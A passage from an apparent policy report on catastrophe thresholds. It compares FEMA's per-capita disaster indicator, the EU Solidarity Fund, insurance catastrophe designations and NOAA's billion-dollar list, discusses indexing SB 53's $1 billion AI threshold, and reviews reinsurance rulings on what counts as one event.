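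FEMA then did not change the figure for 13 years, while consumer prices rose by 51 percent. In 1998 it considered an increase to $1.51 but dropped the idea after hearing from state emergency officials. In 1999 it wrote the indicator into regulation and began indexing it, starting from $1. The indexing therefore preserved the indicator's 1999 real value, which was about a third below that of 1986.

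It also tied the figure to prices, which was a mistake because FEMA had chosen the original $1 as a share of income, and incomes usually grow faster than prices. By 1999 average personal income was 145 percent above its 1983 level. In 2012 GAO calculated that the indicator would have been $2.07 rather than $1.35 if FEMA had adjusted it for all the inflation since 1986, and $3.57 if it had followed personal income. Average personal income is now more than six times its 1983 level, so an indicator set at the original share of income would be above $6.

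State budgets show the same drift. Delaware's line was 0.063 percent of the state's budget in 1987 and 0.032 percent in 2018, FEMA found.

FEMA adds a smaller error by using the same census figures for ten years. In 2009 it was still calculating Nevada's threshold from the 2000 census, which gave $2.6 million. An up-to-date population estimate would have given $3.5 million. In Puerto Rico, where the population was falling, the old census made the threshold too high.

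### Four attempts to raise the line

FEMA's first alternative, in 2016 and 2017, was a deductible, a set amount of disaster costs that each state would have had to bear before federal money paid for permanent rebuilding. A state could have reduced its deductible by buying insurance or investing in protection against future disasters. The plan would have made the jump in aid at the threshold less abrupt, because a state above the threshold would still have borne the first part of the cost. FEMA withdrew the plan after criticism from state and local officials, who disliked its complex measure of fiscal capacity, which combined taxable resources, the budget surplus or deficit, reserves and the state's bond rating.

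Congress told FEMA in 2018 to review its criteria, and in December 2020 the agency proposed a simpler change. It would have raised the indicator from $1.50 to $2.32 to make up for missed inflation, then adjusted it for each state's total taxable resources, a Treasury estimate of all the income a state could tax. FEMA preferred this measure to actual tax revenue because a rich state with low taxes would otherwise look poor. The proposal would also have used yearly population estimates and raised the minimum from $1 million to $1,535,000, according to Congressional Research Service (2022).

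The rule, which never took effect, would have brought increases of 2 to 149 percent, depending on the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Will Disaster-Stricken Communities Receive FEMA Aid?* (2025) reports that FEMA modeled the rule for 2008 to 2017 and found 27 percent fewer major disaster declarations with Public Assistance.

In April 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then FEMA's acting head, drafted a memo that went much further. The research service describes it as a plan to raise the indicator "by 400%". Read literally, that would have raised the figure from $1.89 to $9.45, while quadrupling it would have given $7.56. Of the 76 disasters declared in 2024 for which states had requested Public Assistance and FEMA had posted damage estimates, 53 would have fallen below the raised indicator.

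In the latest proposal, made in May 2026, the FEMA Review Council recommended raising the indicator from $1.94 to $2.99 by adding the inflation of 1986 to 1999, according to the American Planning Association's *Here's How FEMA Could Change*. President Trump had set up the council in 2025 to recommend changes to the agency. FEMA had considered the same correction in 1998 and proposed it in 2020. The council also recommended that states have to spend a minimum amount each year before they can ask for a declaration, according to Smart Cities Dive. It also wanted to stop reimbursing actual costs and instead pay a lump sum under a parametric trigger, based on measurements such as wind speed.

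FEMA could change the indicator without a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council* (2026), although it has suspended earlier attempts after criticism. *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (Stienstra, Horn and colleagues, 2026) reported that Congress and the administration were still considering reforms in September 2026. A month later, the indicator rose to $2.01 through ordinary indexing under the old rule.

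| Change to the indicator | Old figure | New figure | Disasters examined | Share that would have missed the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, full inflation | $1.35 | $2.07 | 2004–2011 | 25 percent |
| GAO, personal income | $1.35 | $3.57 | 2004–2011 | 44 percent |
| Hamilton memo | $1.89 | up 400 percent | 2024 | 70 percent |
| FEMA Review Council | $1.94 | $2.99 | 2012–2025 | 29 percent |

Some of these percentages may be too high. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that teams often stop assessing damage once they have found enough to reach the indicator (DHS OIG 2012). A disaster recorded at $2.10 per person might have reached $3 if the team had kept counting. This particularly affects the count for the 53 disasters of 2024, which relies on the posted damage estimates. GAO's figures should be less affected because they use the amounts FEMA expected to pay.

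### What a higher line would save

The council's proposal would eliminate many disaster declarations but save little money. Disasters that would have fallen below its threshold account for 1.5 billion dollars over 14 years, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026), or about 107 million a year. Public Assistance grants totaled roughly 180 billion dollars over the past five years, according to CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*, or an average of 36 billion a year. The proposal would therefore save about 0.3 percent of annual grant spending. Most of the money goes to a few catastrophes that would exceed any of the proposed thresholds.

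The better argument for a higher threshold is that smaller disasters tie up FEMA's staff. Nearly 30 percent of its workforce was already deployed on them when the 2017 hurricane season began, and the agency had 692 declarations open when Hurricane Harvey reached Texas. FEMA then had to close or hand over field offices to free staff for the hurricanes. FEMA also complains that in a small state, damage to one building or a washed-out dirt road can be enough to meet the threshold.

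The threshold for federal aid may also affect how well states prepare. In a GAO study of ten states, some said they could manage without a dedicated disaster reserve because they generally relied on the federal government for most of the cost. A higher threshold might persuade such states to save or insure more, but it would do so by leaving them with bills they had not planned for.

State emergency officials object that they lack the staff and money to take on more, especially as floods and fires get worse. Critics of the 2020 proposal added that states already handle most incidents without federal help, so the indicator shows only part of what they pay for. Some states doubt that taxable resources, which FEMA already uses for Individual Assistance, reflect what a state can spend on a disaster. This seems fair, since a state can't raise new taxes in the week after a disaster.

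Small and rural places have the strongest objection to a higher indicator. The National League of Cities' *FEMA Review Council Final Report Signals Major Shift in Federal Disaster Policy* (2026) warns that it would make it harder for them to qualify. But the California county with 500 dollars of damage per resident is already far below the indicator, and would be below it even if FEMA cut it in half, because FEMA divides the damage by the population of the whole state. Raising the indicator to make up for past inflation would be reasonable if FEMA also adopted a firm test for local damage, instead of leaving that to its judgment.

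### The EU Solidarity Fund

The EU Solidarity Fund measures damage against national income. The EU created the fund through Regulation No 2012/2002, after severe floods in central Europe in 2002, and amended the regulation in 2014 and 2020. Member states and countries negotiating to join the EU can apply.

| Type of event | What the fund measures | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Major natural disaster | direct damage in the country | more than 3 billion euros in 2011 prices, or more than 0.6 percent of gross national income |
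| Regional natural disaster | direct damage in the region | more than 1.5 percent of the region's gross domestic product |
| Major public health emergency | public spending on the response | more than 1.5 billion euros in 2011 prices, or more than 0.3 percent of gross national income |

Where there are two figures, a country has to exceed only one, so the lower figure is its threshold. EU prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2011, so 3 billion euros in 2011 prices is about 4.2 billion today. Germany's national income is around 4.4 trillion euros, and 0.6 percent of that is about 26 billion, so its threshold is the 4.2 billion. Malta's national income is around 20 billion euros, so its threshold is 0.6 percent of that, or about 120 million.

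The fixed amount therefore makes it easier for large economies to qualify. Germany qualifies when damage reaches about 0.1 percent of its national income, or 50 euros per resident, while Malta qualifies only at 0.6 percent, or about 210 euros per resident. If the fund is meant to help countries that cannot cope alone, the fixed amount favors the wrong countries. However, a fund that used only the percentage would almost never help Germany, which pays more into the EU budget than any other member.

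The amount in euros has moved in the opposite direction from FEMA's dollar. The original regulation set it at 3 billion euros in 2002 prices, which was worth about 3.6 billion by 2011. The 2014 amendment kept the figure at 3 billion but moved the base year to 2011, which lowered the real threshold by about a sixth. Inflation does not erode the threshold, because the regulation ties it to prices, and the amount set as a percentage of national income grows with the economy without any adjustment.

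The regional test replaced a vaguer one in 2014. Until then, a country whose damage fell below the national threshold could apply for aid for an "extraordinary" regional disaster if it showed that most of the region's people were affected and that the damage would have lasting effects on living conditions and the economy. Many applications failed. A region now qualifies when damage reaches 1.5 percent of its gross domestic product, or 1 percent for the EU's outermost regions, such as Réunion and the Canary Islands. A region with a gross domestic product of 20 billion euros therefore qualifies at 300 million euros of damage, even in a country whose national threshold is 4.2 billion. If a disaster hits several regions, the fund averages their domestic products, weighting each by the region's share of the damage.

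These regions usually have between 800,000 and 3 million people, so the test would not help a single small town. It also does not help Malta, which counts as a single region and always reaches the national threshold first.

For a major disaster, the fund normally pays 2.5 percent of the damage up to the national threshold and 6 percent of the damage above it:

aid = 0.025 × T + 0.06 × (D − T)

D is the total direct damage and T is the threshold. A storm that did 200 million euros of damage in Malta would bring 3 million euros for the first 120 million of damage and 4.8 million for the rest, or 7.8 million in total. For a regional disaster, the rate is 2.5 percent of all the damage.

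Earthquakes in central Italy in 2016 and 2017 caused about 21.9 billion euros of damage, when Italy's threshold for EU aid was about 3.3 billion. The formula gives about 83 million euros for the damage up to the threshold and 1,116 million for the damage above it. Italy received 1.2 billion euros, or about 5.5 percent of the damage, whereas FEMA's program covers at least three-quarters of eligible public costs. A country that just misses the EU threshold therefore loses much less aid, relative to its damage, than an American state that just misses its own threshold.

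The fund counts private damage towards the threshold but pays for public work, such as repairing infrastructure, sheltering people and cleaning up. A hailstorm that mainly wrecked insured cars could in principle help a country qualify, although the fund would not pay for the cars. FEMA's indicator is more consistent because it measures roughly the costs that Public Assistance would pay.

In 2024 the EU approved just over 1 billion euros from its Solidarity Fund for disasters of the previous year, including about 447 million for floods in Italy and 428 million for floods in Slovenia. The fund has a yearly limit, so it cannot always pay the normal rates. The floods of July 2021 caused around 30 billion euros of damage in Germany. At the normal rates Germany would have received more than 1.5 billion euros, but it received about 613 million.

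The health test dates from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. It measures government spending on the response, since a virus does little damage to property, and its thresholds are half those for natural disasters. In 2021 the EU proposed nearly 530 million euros under this test for 17 member states and 3 candidate countries. So many countries qualified at once that the fund could cover only a small share of each country's costs.

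In July 2025 the European Commission proposed moving disaster aid into a broader facility linked to national and regional spending plans, as part of the EU budget for 2028 to 2034. A larger common reserve could make cuts like Germany's less likely, but the same money would also have to cover other needs.

### Whose capacity an AI threshold would measure

FEMA's indicator and the EU's percentage scale with what a state's residents or a national economy can bear, whereas SB 53 uses a fixed 1 billion dollars. That would be about 4 percent of Malta's national income but only 0.02 percent of Germany's. A relative threshold would make sense for a public fund that compensated places harmed by AI. It would work badly for developers' duties, because a developer cannot know in advance where the harm will fall, and a cyberattack that did moderate damage in 30 countries might be below every country's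 threshold. It would also treat a model as less dangerous if its victims lived in a large country. A fixed amount is therefore better for defining a catastrophe, although a developer's capacity to pay matters when deciding how much insurance it should carry. If legislators index the amount, they should first state whether it is meant to represent constant purchasing power or a constant share of income, because FEMA based its original dollar on income but then adjusted it for inflation.

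## Insurance catastrophe thresholds and inflation

Inflation lowers the real value of any fixed dollar threshold. FEMA's lost value this way for 13 years before the agency indexed it. The insurance industry has had the same problem since 1949, when American insurers began labeling large events as catastrophes to total the claims. Property Claim Services (PCS), which labels catastrophes in the United States, uses a fixed dollar threshold and rarely changes it. The reinsurer Swiss Re adjusts its thresholds every year, and the Insurance Council of Australia doesn't use a numeric threshold.

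### How PCS designates a catastrophe

PCS is a unit of the data company Verisk. It designates a catastrophe when it expects an event in the United States to cause more than $25 million in insured property losses and to affect a significant number of policyholders and insurers, according to Verisk's *Everything You Need to Know about PCS*. It then gives the event a serial number, which insurers use to track their claims from it. The designation also matters for contracts such as industry loss warranties, which pay the buyer if the whole industry's loss from an event exceeds an agreed amount. These contracts often rely on PCS's figure for the industry's loss.

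PCS does not define a "significant" number of policyholders, but the requirement separates catastrophes from large single losses. A warehouse fire that costs one company $40 million would not qualify, but a hailstorm that does $26 million of damage to thousands of cars probably would.

The insured-loss figure excludes uninsured damage, public property, crops and claims on the federal flood insurance program. It can therefore be a poor guide to how bad an event was. For example, PCS left the 2019 bombings in Sri Lanka, which killed more than 250 people, off its worldwide list of terrorist attacks because the insured loss was below $25 million.

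PCS usually publishes a first estimate about two weeks after a catastrophe. It surveys insurers, aiming for at least 70 percent of the market in each affected state, and scales up the result. In Verisk's example, companies with 80 percent of the home insurance market report $1 billion in losses, so the estimate for all homes is $1.25 billion. For commercial property, companies with 58 percent of the market report $1.3 billion. Scaling that up the same way would give $2.24 billion, but the estimate in the example is $1.6 billion. PCS relies more on judgment for commercial losses because they are few and large.

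If the first estimate exceeds $250 million, PCS repeats the survey until the estimate stabilizes. That took four months for Hurricane Irene and about 24 months for Hurricane Katrina.

### The PCS threshold since 1949

PCS and its predecessors have raised the American threshold twice.

| In force from | Threshold | Equivalent in 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $1 million | about $14 million |
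| 1982 | $5 million | about $17 million |
| 1997 | $25 million | about $52 million |

Both increases exceeded inflation, which would have raised the first figure only to about $4 million by 1982 and the second to about $8.3 million by 1997. The second increase also made statistics from before 1997 not directly comparable with later ones, because a storm with $10 million in insured losses counted as a catastrophe in 1996 but not in 1997.

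The threshold has not changed since 1997. Insurance Journal (2001) gave it as $25 million, and Verisk still lists that figure on its website. Inflation has halved its value since 1997, but it is still higher in real terms than the original $1 million. As a share of national output it is much lower than the original, because $1 million in 1949 was equivalent to well over $100 million now. Whether insurers have become stricter or looser about what they call a "catastrophe" therefore depends on whether the threshold is adjusted for inflation or for growth in national output.

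PCS also set a lower threshold of $5 million for terrorism in the United States, to match the federal terrorism insurance law (Verisk 2005). The figure in that law hasn't changed either. For cyber catastrophes, PCS requires an expected insured loss of at least $250 million worldwide and a common cause.

A fixed figure loses value fastest where inflation is high. In Turkey, Verisk's 2022 guide sets the threshold at 30 million lira, which was then about $2 million and is now well under $1 million. (The website lists an even lower figure, 10 million lira.)

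### Swiss Re's yearly adjustment

Swiss Re counts catastrophes worldwide in its *sigma* studies. It includes an event that meets any one of the criteria below, which come from Swiss Re (2016) and Swiss Re (2026).

| Criterion | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss, shipping | $19.7 million | $27.4 million |
| Insured loss, aviation | $39.3 million | $54.9 million |
| Insured loss, other events | $48.8 million | $68.1 million |
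| Total economic loss | $97.7 million | $136.3 million |
| Dead or missing | 20 | 20 |
| Injured | 50 | 50 |
| Homeless | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Swiss Re's monetary thresholds rose by about 40 percent in ten years, roughly in line with American consumer prices. Swiss Re did not change the casualty thresholds, which makes sense because inflation does not affect how serious 20 deaths are. Using both kinds of criteria also prevents omissions like the one in Sri Lanka, since an attack that kills 250 people qualifies even if nobody had insurance.

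Swiss Re also converts past losses to current prices. Since the threshold and the losses rise together, a storm that fell well short of the threshold in 2015 does not later become a catastrophe just because prices rose.

### Australian declarations without a figure

The Insurance Council of Australia makes a declaration when it expects an event to materially affect normal operations for policyholders and insurers, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The 2022 major floods*. The three grades of declaration are significant event, catastrophe and extraordinary catastrophe. A significant event can become a catastrophe if claims grow in number or complexity or the damage spreads, according to the Council's *Current events*. Insurers give priority to policyholders affected by a catastrophe and send specialists to the area.

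This method is quick. Insurance Journal's *Australian Insurers Declare Catastrophe for Losses from East Coast Flooding* (2020) reported that the Insurance Council of Australia declared a catastrophe for the east coast storms in February 2020, when insurers had received 10,000 claims worth an estimated $45 million and expected many more. In December 2025, the council declared the attack at Bondi a significant event two days after it happened, in its *Declaration of terrorism incident* (2025), which cited no loss figure.

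The grades do not follow the final cost closely. A 2023 hailstorm in Newcastle remained a "significant event", although the Insurance Council of Australia puts its claims at A$373 million. This inconsistency does little harm when a declaration mainly speeds up claims handling, but it would be harder to defend if a declaration exposed a company to penalties.

### The American list of billion-dollar disasters

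The closest precedent for the $1 billion threshold in AI law is a list of weather disasters that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) began publishing in the late 1990s. The list covers disasters since 1980 that caused at least $1 billion in damage.

NOAA called the figure "an arbitrary threshold". It defended the figure on the grounds that disasters above it account for more than 80 percent of the damage from all recorded weather and climate events, and that records of smaller disasters are less complete. Those are reasonable grounds for a statistic, but they depend on decades of loss records, which AI legislators do not have. Being on NOAA's list also has no legal consequence in itself. There is no evidence that SB 53's drafters took their figure from NOAA.

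The two figures also measure different things. NOAA counted insured and uninsured damage to buildings, vehicles, crops and infrastructure, plus business interruption and the cost of fighting wildfires. It left out health care, deaths, environmental damage and wider supply-chain losses. A month of lost production at an undamaged factory would probably not count under SB 53's property test.

NOAA stopped updating its list of billion-dollar disasters in May 2025. Adam Smith, the climatologist who had led the work for more than a decade, had left in April after facing pressure to stop, according to Carrier Management (2025). The nonprofit Climate Central hired Smith and relaunched the list with the same method on October 22, 2025 (Climate Central, 2025). By September 2026 it contained 453 disasters costing a total of more than $3.2 trillion, according to Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar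 Weather and Climate Disasters*.

### How old disasters join the list

Until 2011 NOAA counted each disaster in the prices of its own year. It then began converting past losses to current prices:

loss today = original loss × (consumer price index today / index in the year of the disaster)

The threshold stays at $1 billion while damage is adjusted for inflation, so old disasters can cross it decades later. A storm that did $270 million of damage in 1980 would have reached $998 million in 2023 prices and $1.03 billion in 2024 prices, joining the list 44 years after it happened. Climate Central's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that several older disasters join the list this way every year.

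These additions are hard to count fully because NOAA did not document the changes between versions. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute, found 18 versions from March 2020 to April 2024 in an unadvertised folder on NOAA's website. *Billion Dollar Disasters on Steroids* (Pielke 2024) reports that NOAA added 91 disasters over that period, 30 of which had happened before 2020. Two of the 30 had always been above $1 billion and another had not yet reached it, so inflation alone can explain at most 27. NOAA added most of these 30 disasters years later than it should have.

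Older disasters may no longer be added to the list when inflation raises their cost above $1 billion. Climate Central's *Time Series* lists 403 disasters for 1980 to 2024 in 2026 prices, the same number NOAA counted in 2024 prices. Prices rose by about 6 percent between those years, so any older disaster that had been just below $1 billion should have been added.

Growth in exposed property also adds disasters to the list, and the price adjustment does not correct for it. The American economy grew about tenfold in current dollars between 1980 and 2024. If damage grows with the economy, a storm that did $1 billion of damage in 2024 would have done only about $98 million in 1980. To make the list, a 1980 storm had to do about $260 million of damage, which equals $1 billion in 2024 prices. Nobody can say exactly how many recent entries this growth explains, because that depends on what stood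 in each storm's path.

### The dispute over the trend

NOAA's national list of billion-dollar disasters records an average of about three a year in the 1980s and 19 a year over the past decade. Politicians and federal agencies have cited the list as evidence that climate change is making weather more destructive. Pielke (2024) argues in *Scientific integrity and U.S. “Billion Dollar Disasters”* that economic losses cannot show this unless they are adjusted for population and wealth. NOAA acknowledged that both matter but did not adjust the list for them. Pielke is right that we can't tell from a rising count alone whether the weather is worse or there is more property to damage.

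Pielke's argument that disasters have become less costly relative to the economy is weaker. He calculates that losses per disaster have fallen by about 80 percent as a share of national output since 1980. Fix (2025) attacks this calculation in *Roger Pielke Jr.’s Appallingly Bad Analysis of Billion Dollar Disasters*. The calculation is flawed because, as the economy grows, a fixed real threshold includes disasters that are smaller relative to output, which lowers the average. The total cost of the listed disasters rose from roughly 0.18 percent of output in the 1980s to about 0.5 percent in 2015–2024. This increase is also uncertain, because small disasters from the 1980s are more likely to be missing from the list, and a separate database that Pielke cites shows no increase between 1990 and 2019.

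The loss estimates are also in dispute. NOAA put the damage from Hurricane Idalia in 2023 at about $3.5 billion, although insured losses were only about $310 million. The National Hurricane Center traditionally estimated total losses by doubling insured losses, which would put Idalia well under $1 billion. NOAA said that much of its data was proprietary. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding NOAA's "Billion-Dollar Disasters"* (2025) reports that NOAA also said its methods were described in a peer-reviewed article and its estimates changed because the input data did. If a company's liability depended on whether Idalia had crossed the threshold, a court would need to see the proprietary data.

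### What a fixed billion dollars will be worth

If a law sets a figure X and prices rise at a rate i each year, the figure's real value after n years is

real value = X / (1 + i)^n

For 1 billion dollars set in 2025 and inflation of 3 percent, this gives:

- after 10 years, $1 billion / 1.344 = $744 million
- after 20 years, $1 billion / 1.806 = $554 million

The threshold loses half its value in a little over 23 years. If the amount of property exposed to harm also grows by 2 percent a year, an incident that would have caused $373 million of damage in 2025 would cause $1 billion in 2045.

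Inflation also makes the property-damage test in SB 53's definition easier to meet over time, while the casualty test stays the same. In 2025, the ratio of the two thresholds, $1 billion and 50 people, was $20 million a person. By 2045, it would be about $11 million a person in 2025 prices.

### Indexing an AI threshold

An AI statute could index its $1 billion damage threshold to consumer prices, index it to income, or require a periodic review. With 3 percent inflation, a consumer-price index would raise the threshold to $1.34 billion in 2035 and $1.81 billion in 2045, keeping its real value constant. If incomes grew by 4 percent a year, an income index would raise it to $1.48 billion and then $2.19 billion, so developers could disregard larger real losses as the country got richer. That might suit a compensation fund, but it is hard to justify for a safety duty. A review every ten years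 could take account of the cost of real AI incidents, but it would let the threshold's real value fall to about $766 million by the ninth year, and further if the reviewers did nothing. The best combination is a yearly consumer-price adjustment to the dollar threshold, no adjustment to the 50-person threshold, and a periodic review of both. California could add the review by extending the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations to the definition of catastrophic risk. These changes are not urgent, because a developer's forecast of the damage a model might do will be off by far more than 3 percent. But writing indexing into the law now would be easier than making up for past inflation later, which FEMA has tried and failed to do.

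## Deciding which losses belong to one event

Indexing keeps a money threshold at the same real value, but whether losses reach the threshold also depends on which losses count as one event. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have written the most detailed definitions of an event because many of their contracts pay per event. *Reinsurance and the Law of Aggregation* explains that under a typical catastrophe contract, the insurer pays the first part of the loss from each "loss occurrence", called the retention, and the reinsurer pays the rest up to a limit.

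### Hours clauses

Catastrophe contracts usually combine a cause requirement with a time limit. The losses must result directly from one catastrophe, so an insurer can't add an unrelated kitchen fire to its storm losses just because both happened on the same night. An hours clause limits the occurrence to losses within a fixed number of consecutive hours. The hours clauses in the two contracts in the COVID cases described below were based on LPO 98, a market wording from the 1960s, according to CMS's *High Court rules in favour of reinsureds seeking recovery of UK COVID-19*.

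A common limit for wind is 72 hours. Floods often get longer because water can take weeks to rise and move downstream. Some contracts allow 168 hours for a flood. The COVID contracts allowed 504 hours, or three weeks, for a flood and 168 hours for any peril they didn't name.

The insurer chooses the date and time when the period starts. If the catastrophe lasts longer than the period, the insurer may divide it into two or more occurrences, but the periods normally can't overlap. Some clauses also limit the area. LPO 98 adds riot losses together only within one city or town, and some American wildfire clauses use a radius, such as 150 miles around a point the insurer picks.

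Suppose a windstorm lasts five days, and an insurer has a 72-hour clause and a retention of £10 million per occurrence. Its losses are £6 million on Monday, £9 million on Tuesday, £8 million on Wednesday, £7 million on Thursday and £9 million on Friday, or £39 million in all. For each window the reinsurer pays

recovery = losses in the window − retention

or nothing if the losses are below the retention.

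| Choice of window | Losses counted | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Wednesday only | £23 million | £13 million |
| Tuesday to Thursday only | £24 million | £14 million |
| Monday to Wednesday, then Thursday and Friday | £23 million and £16 million | £13 million + £6 million = £19 million |
| No time limit | £39 million | £29 million |

An insurer that claims for a second window must bear a second retention, but here the second window covers enough extra losses to make that worthwhile. If the losses on Thursday and Friday had been only £3 million and £4 million, the insurer would have recovered nothing from a second window, because the £7 million total would not have exceeded the retention. It would have claimed only for Monday to Wednesday and borne the £7 million itself.

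A cap on each payment can change which side wants the losses combined. If the cap were £15 million, the insurer would receive £15 million for a single occurrence with no time limit, but would still receive a total of £19 million for the two windows.

### Two planes at the World Trade Center

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Silverstein Properties and its insurers disputed whether the two plane crashes at the World Trade Center were one occurrence or two. Silverstein had just taken a 99-year lease on the complex and bought about $3.5 billion of cover "per occurrence" from roughly two dozen insurers. The destruction cost far more than that, so Silverstein and the other owners could recover up to $3.5 billion if the crashes were one occurrence and up to $7 billion if they were two.

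Only one insurer had issued its final policy by the day of the attacks. The others were bound by preliminary agreements, so the courts had to establish which draft wording each had accepted. In its 2003 opinion, the appeal court went through the emails and faxes insurer by insurer (*World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, OpenJurist).

Silverstein's broker had sent out a form called WilProp, which treated all losses attributable to "one cause or to one series of similar causes" as one occurrence, no matter when or where they happened. The court held that two hijacked planes, crashed 16 minutes apart under a single plan, were at least a series of similar causes, and that no reasonable jury could find otherwise. The three insurers in that appeal that had accepted WilProp therefore owed for one occurrence. They carried only $112 million of the cover, about 3 percent,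 according to *Jury Must Decide Occurrence Issue* (2003).

The insurer Travelers had insisted on its own form, which did not define "occurrence". After Travelers agreed to provide cover, the broker listed more than 76 differences between the two forms but did not include the missing definition. Silverstein argued that the word had a settled meaning in New York law, under which there had been two occurrences. The court found the word ambiguous and left its meaning to a jury, which could consider evidence of what the parties had intended.

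In December 2004 a jury found that the World Trade Center attacks were two occurrences under the policies that left the question open, which was worth up to $1.1 billion more to Silverstein (Pasich, *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, 2005). The appeal court upheld the verdicts from both phases of the trial in October 2006 (Cozen O'Connor, *Insurance Coverage Observer*, 2007). The attacks therefore counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, and Silverstein could recover at most about $4.6 billion.

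### The unities test

When a contract uses "event" or "occurrence" without defining it, English courts ask whether the losses have enough in common in time, place, cause and, where people caused them, intention to count as one event. The judge considers these "unities" from the viewpoint of an informed observer in the insured's position. The High Court's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026) reviews the earlier cases and describes the unities as aids to judgment, not a checklist.

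A contract that adds up losses by "cause" usually combines more of them than one that adds them up by "event". A cause can be a continuing state of affairs, or even something that failed to happen, whereas an event happens at a particular time and place.

In 2003, the Court of Appeal considered whether aircraft losses that followed Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait belonged to one event. Iraqi troops captured Kuwait's airport and flew 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft to Iraq. A British Airways 747 remained at the airport and was badly damaged later, apparently by coalition fire. The court held that the capture of the airport was the event that caused the loss of the Kuwaiti aircraft, but not the loss of the 747. It required a significant causal link, because accepting a weak one would allow losses to be traced back through earlier causes without limit.

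Attacks that share a plan don't always count as one event. In 2013 the English High Court upheld an arbitration award that applied the unities to the World Trade Center attacks and found two events. Under WilProp, the same plot had been enough to make the attacks a single occurrence.

Judges also look at whether anyone can separate the effects of successive acts. After September 11, US authorities issued repeated warnings about travel, and a cruise company lost bookings. An English judge treated the warnings as one occurrence because nobody could say which of them had put off which passengers. In a later case about 760 pubs, however, another judge held that the British government's COVID advice of March 16, 2020 to avoid pubs and its instruction of March 20 to close them were separate occurrences, because each was a new and more severe step. The insurers had wanted a single occurrence because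 the policy capped the payout at £2.5 million per occurrence.

### A pandemic as a catastrophe

On March 18, 2020 the British government decided to close nurseries from March 20. Two insurers, Covéa and Markel, covered nurseries' lost income and claimed on their own property catastrophe reinsurance. Covéa claimed about £69.3 million, according to Casemine's *Unipolsai Assicurazioni Spa v Covéa Insurance Plc*, and its retention was £10 million.

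Each dispute went to a separate arbitration panel, and in 2024 Mr Justice Foxton decided both appeals in one High Court judgment. The reinsurers argued that a catastrophe had to be sudden and violent, be capable of causing physical damage, and pass the unities test.

Foxton rejected all three arguments, as CMS, whose lawyers acted for Markel, explains. The contracts allowed 504 hours for a flood and treated riots across a whole city as one occurrence, so a catastrophe could clearly be spread over time and space. They also covered occurrences "of whatsoever nature", and property insurers had extended their policies to closures without damage. Foxton did not attempt a complete definition, but said that in this context a catastrophe:

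- can directly cause individual losses
- is a coherent and identifiable happening that would be catastrophic even without the insurer's losses
- has a beginning and an end that people can broadly identify
- brings a large change for the worse

A long recession would probably fail this test, because it is hard to identify as a single happening or to say when it began.

Covéa's arbitration panel identified the catastrophe as the surge in infections up to March 18, while Markel's panel accepted the closure order "as necessitated by the pandemic" as the catastrophe. Foxton allowed both findings to stand. This leaves insurers some choice about how to describe a catastrophe, which could matter a lot if the catastrophe began a week earlier under one description than under the other.

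### When a closed business suffers its loss

The nurseries remained closed until July, but the contracts limited each event to losses that occurred within 168 hours. The reinsurers argued that a closed business loses money day by day, so only the first week's losses counted. If Covéa's £69.3 million had built up evenly over 15 weeks, the first week's loss would have been about £4.6 million, less than half of the retention, and the reinsurer would have paid nothing. Markel's panel accepted this argument, but Covéa's panel rejected it.

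Foxton held that the clause limits when individual losses occur, not how long the catastrophe lasts. A nursery's whole loss occurred when it could no longer use its premises. Insurers already treat all the income lost after a fire as occurring on the date of the fire, and they calculate the loss over the whole closure, minus saved costs, instead of adding up daily losses. On this reading, about £59.3 million of Covéa's claim was above the retention.

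The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in Covéa's case on September 30, 2024. The dispute between Markel and its reinsurer had settled before the hearing. The appeal judges treated the finding of a catastrophe as a judgment the panel was entitled to make, according to *Property catastrophe excess of loss reinsurance* (2024) by 4 Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Covéa's reinsurer. The ruling therefore establishes that an outbreak can be a catastrophe under such a contract, not that it must be. The judges also noted that the reinsurer's reading of the hours clause would have made the cover almost useless for closures, because losses from a week of interruption would rarely exceed £10 million.

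That is a sensible way to read a clause written for storms and fires, but it makes the result depend heavily on exactly when a loss begins. If a nursery closed within the 168 hours, its months of lost income would count toward the event, but a closure just an hour later would need a second window and a second retention.

### 174 cancellations, seven groups

In April 2026 the High Court ruled on another COVID reinsurance dispute, this time about cancelled conferences, trade shows and sports events, including Wimbledon. The insurer had paid 174 claims in six American states and England. Its reinsurance had a deductible of $1 million, which works like a retention. The insurer grouped its losses into seven events, one for each jurisdiction, for a total claim of about $177 million. The reinsurers treated every cancelled conference as a separate event. On that basis, only 40 losses exceeded the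 deductible, which reduced the bill to $37.5 million.

The reinsurers relied on a passage in the contract that defined "Any One Event" as any one conference or exhibition. Mr Justice Waksman held that this definition did not govern the payment clause, where losses "arising out of one event" meant losses with the same cause. The history of the contracts supported this reading, because the insurer had earlier added together several cancellations caused by Hurricane Irma.

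But the insurer could not treat a series of government measures as one event. California declared an emergency on March 4, 2020, told organizers on March 11 to cancel or postpone gatherings of more than 250 people, and extended this to all non-essential gatherings on March 16. The judge considered these to be different kinds of measures and assigned each cancellation to a particular one. The emergency declaration alone was too general to count as the cause.

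A single measure could still account for cancellations long afterwards. The judge found that the announcement of March 11, 2020 was an effective cause of a trade show's cancellation in May 2021. But he rejected a claim for scout camps that had stopped on the day of the announcement, because it wasn't clear that any camp would have had 250 people. Most of the 174 claims succeeded, and most of those will be combined with others from the same jurisdiction.

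### Cyberattacks on many networks

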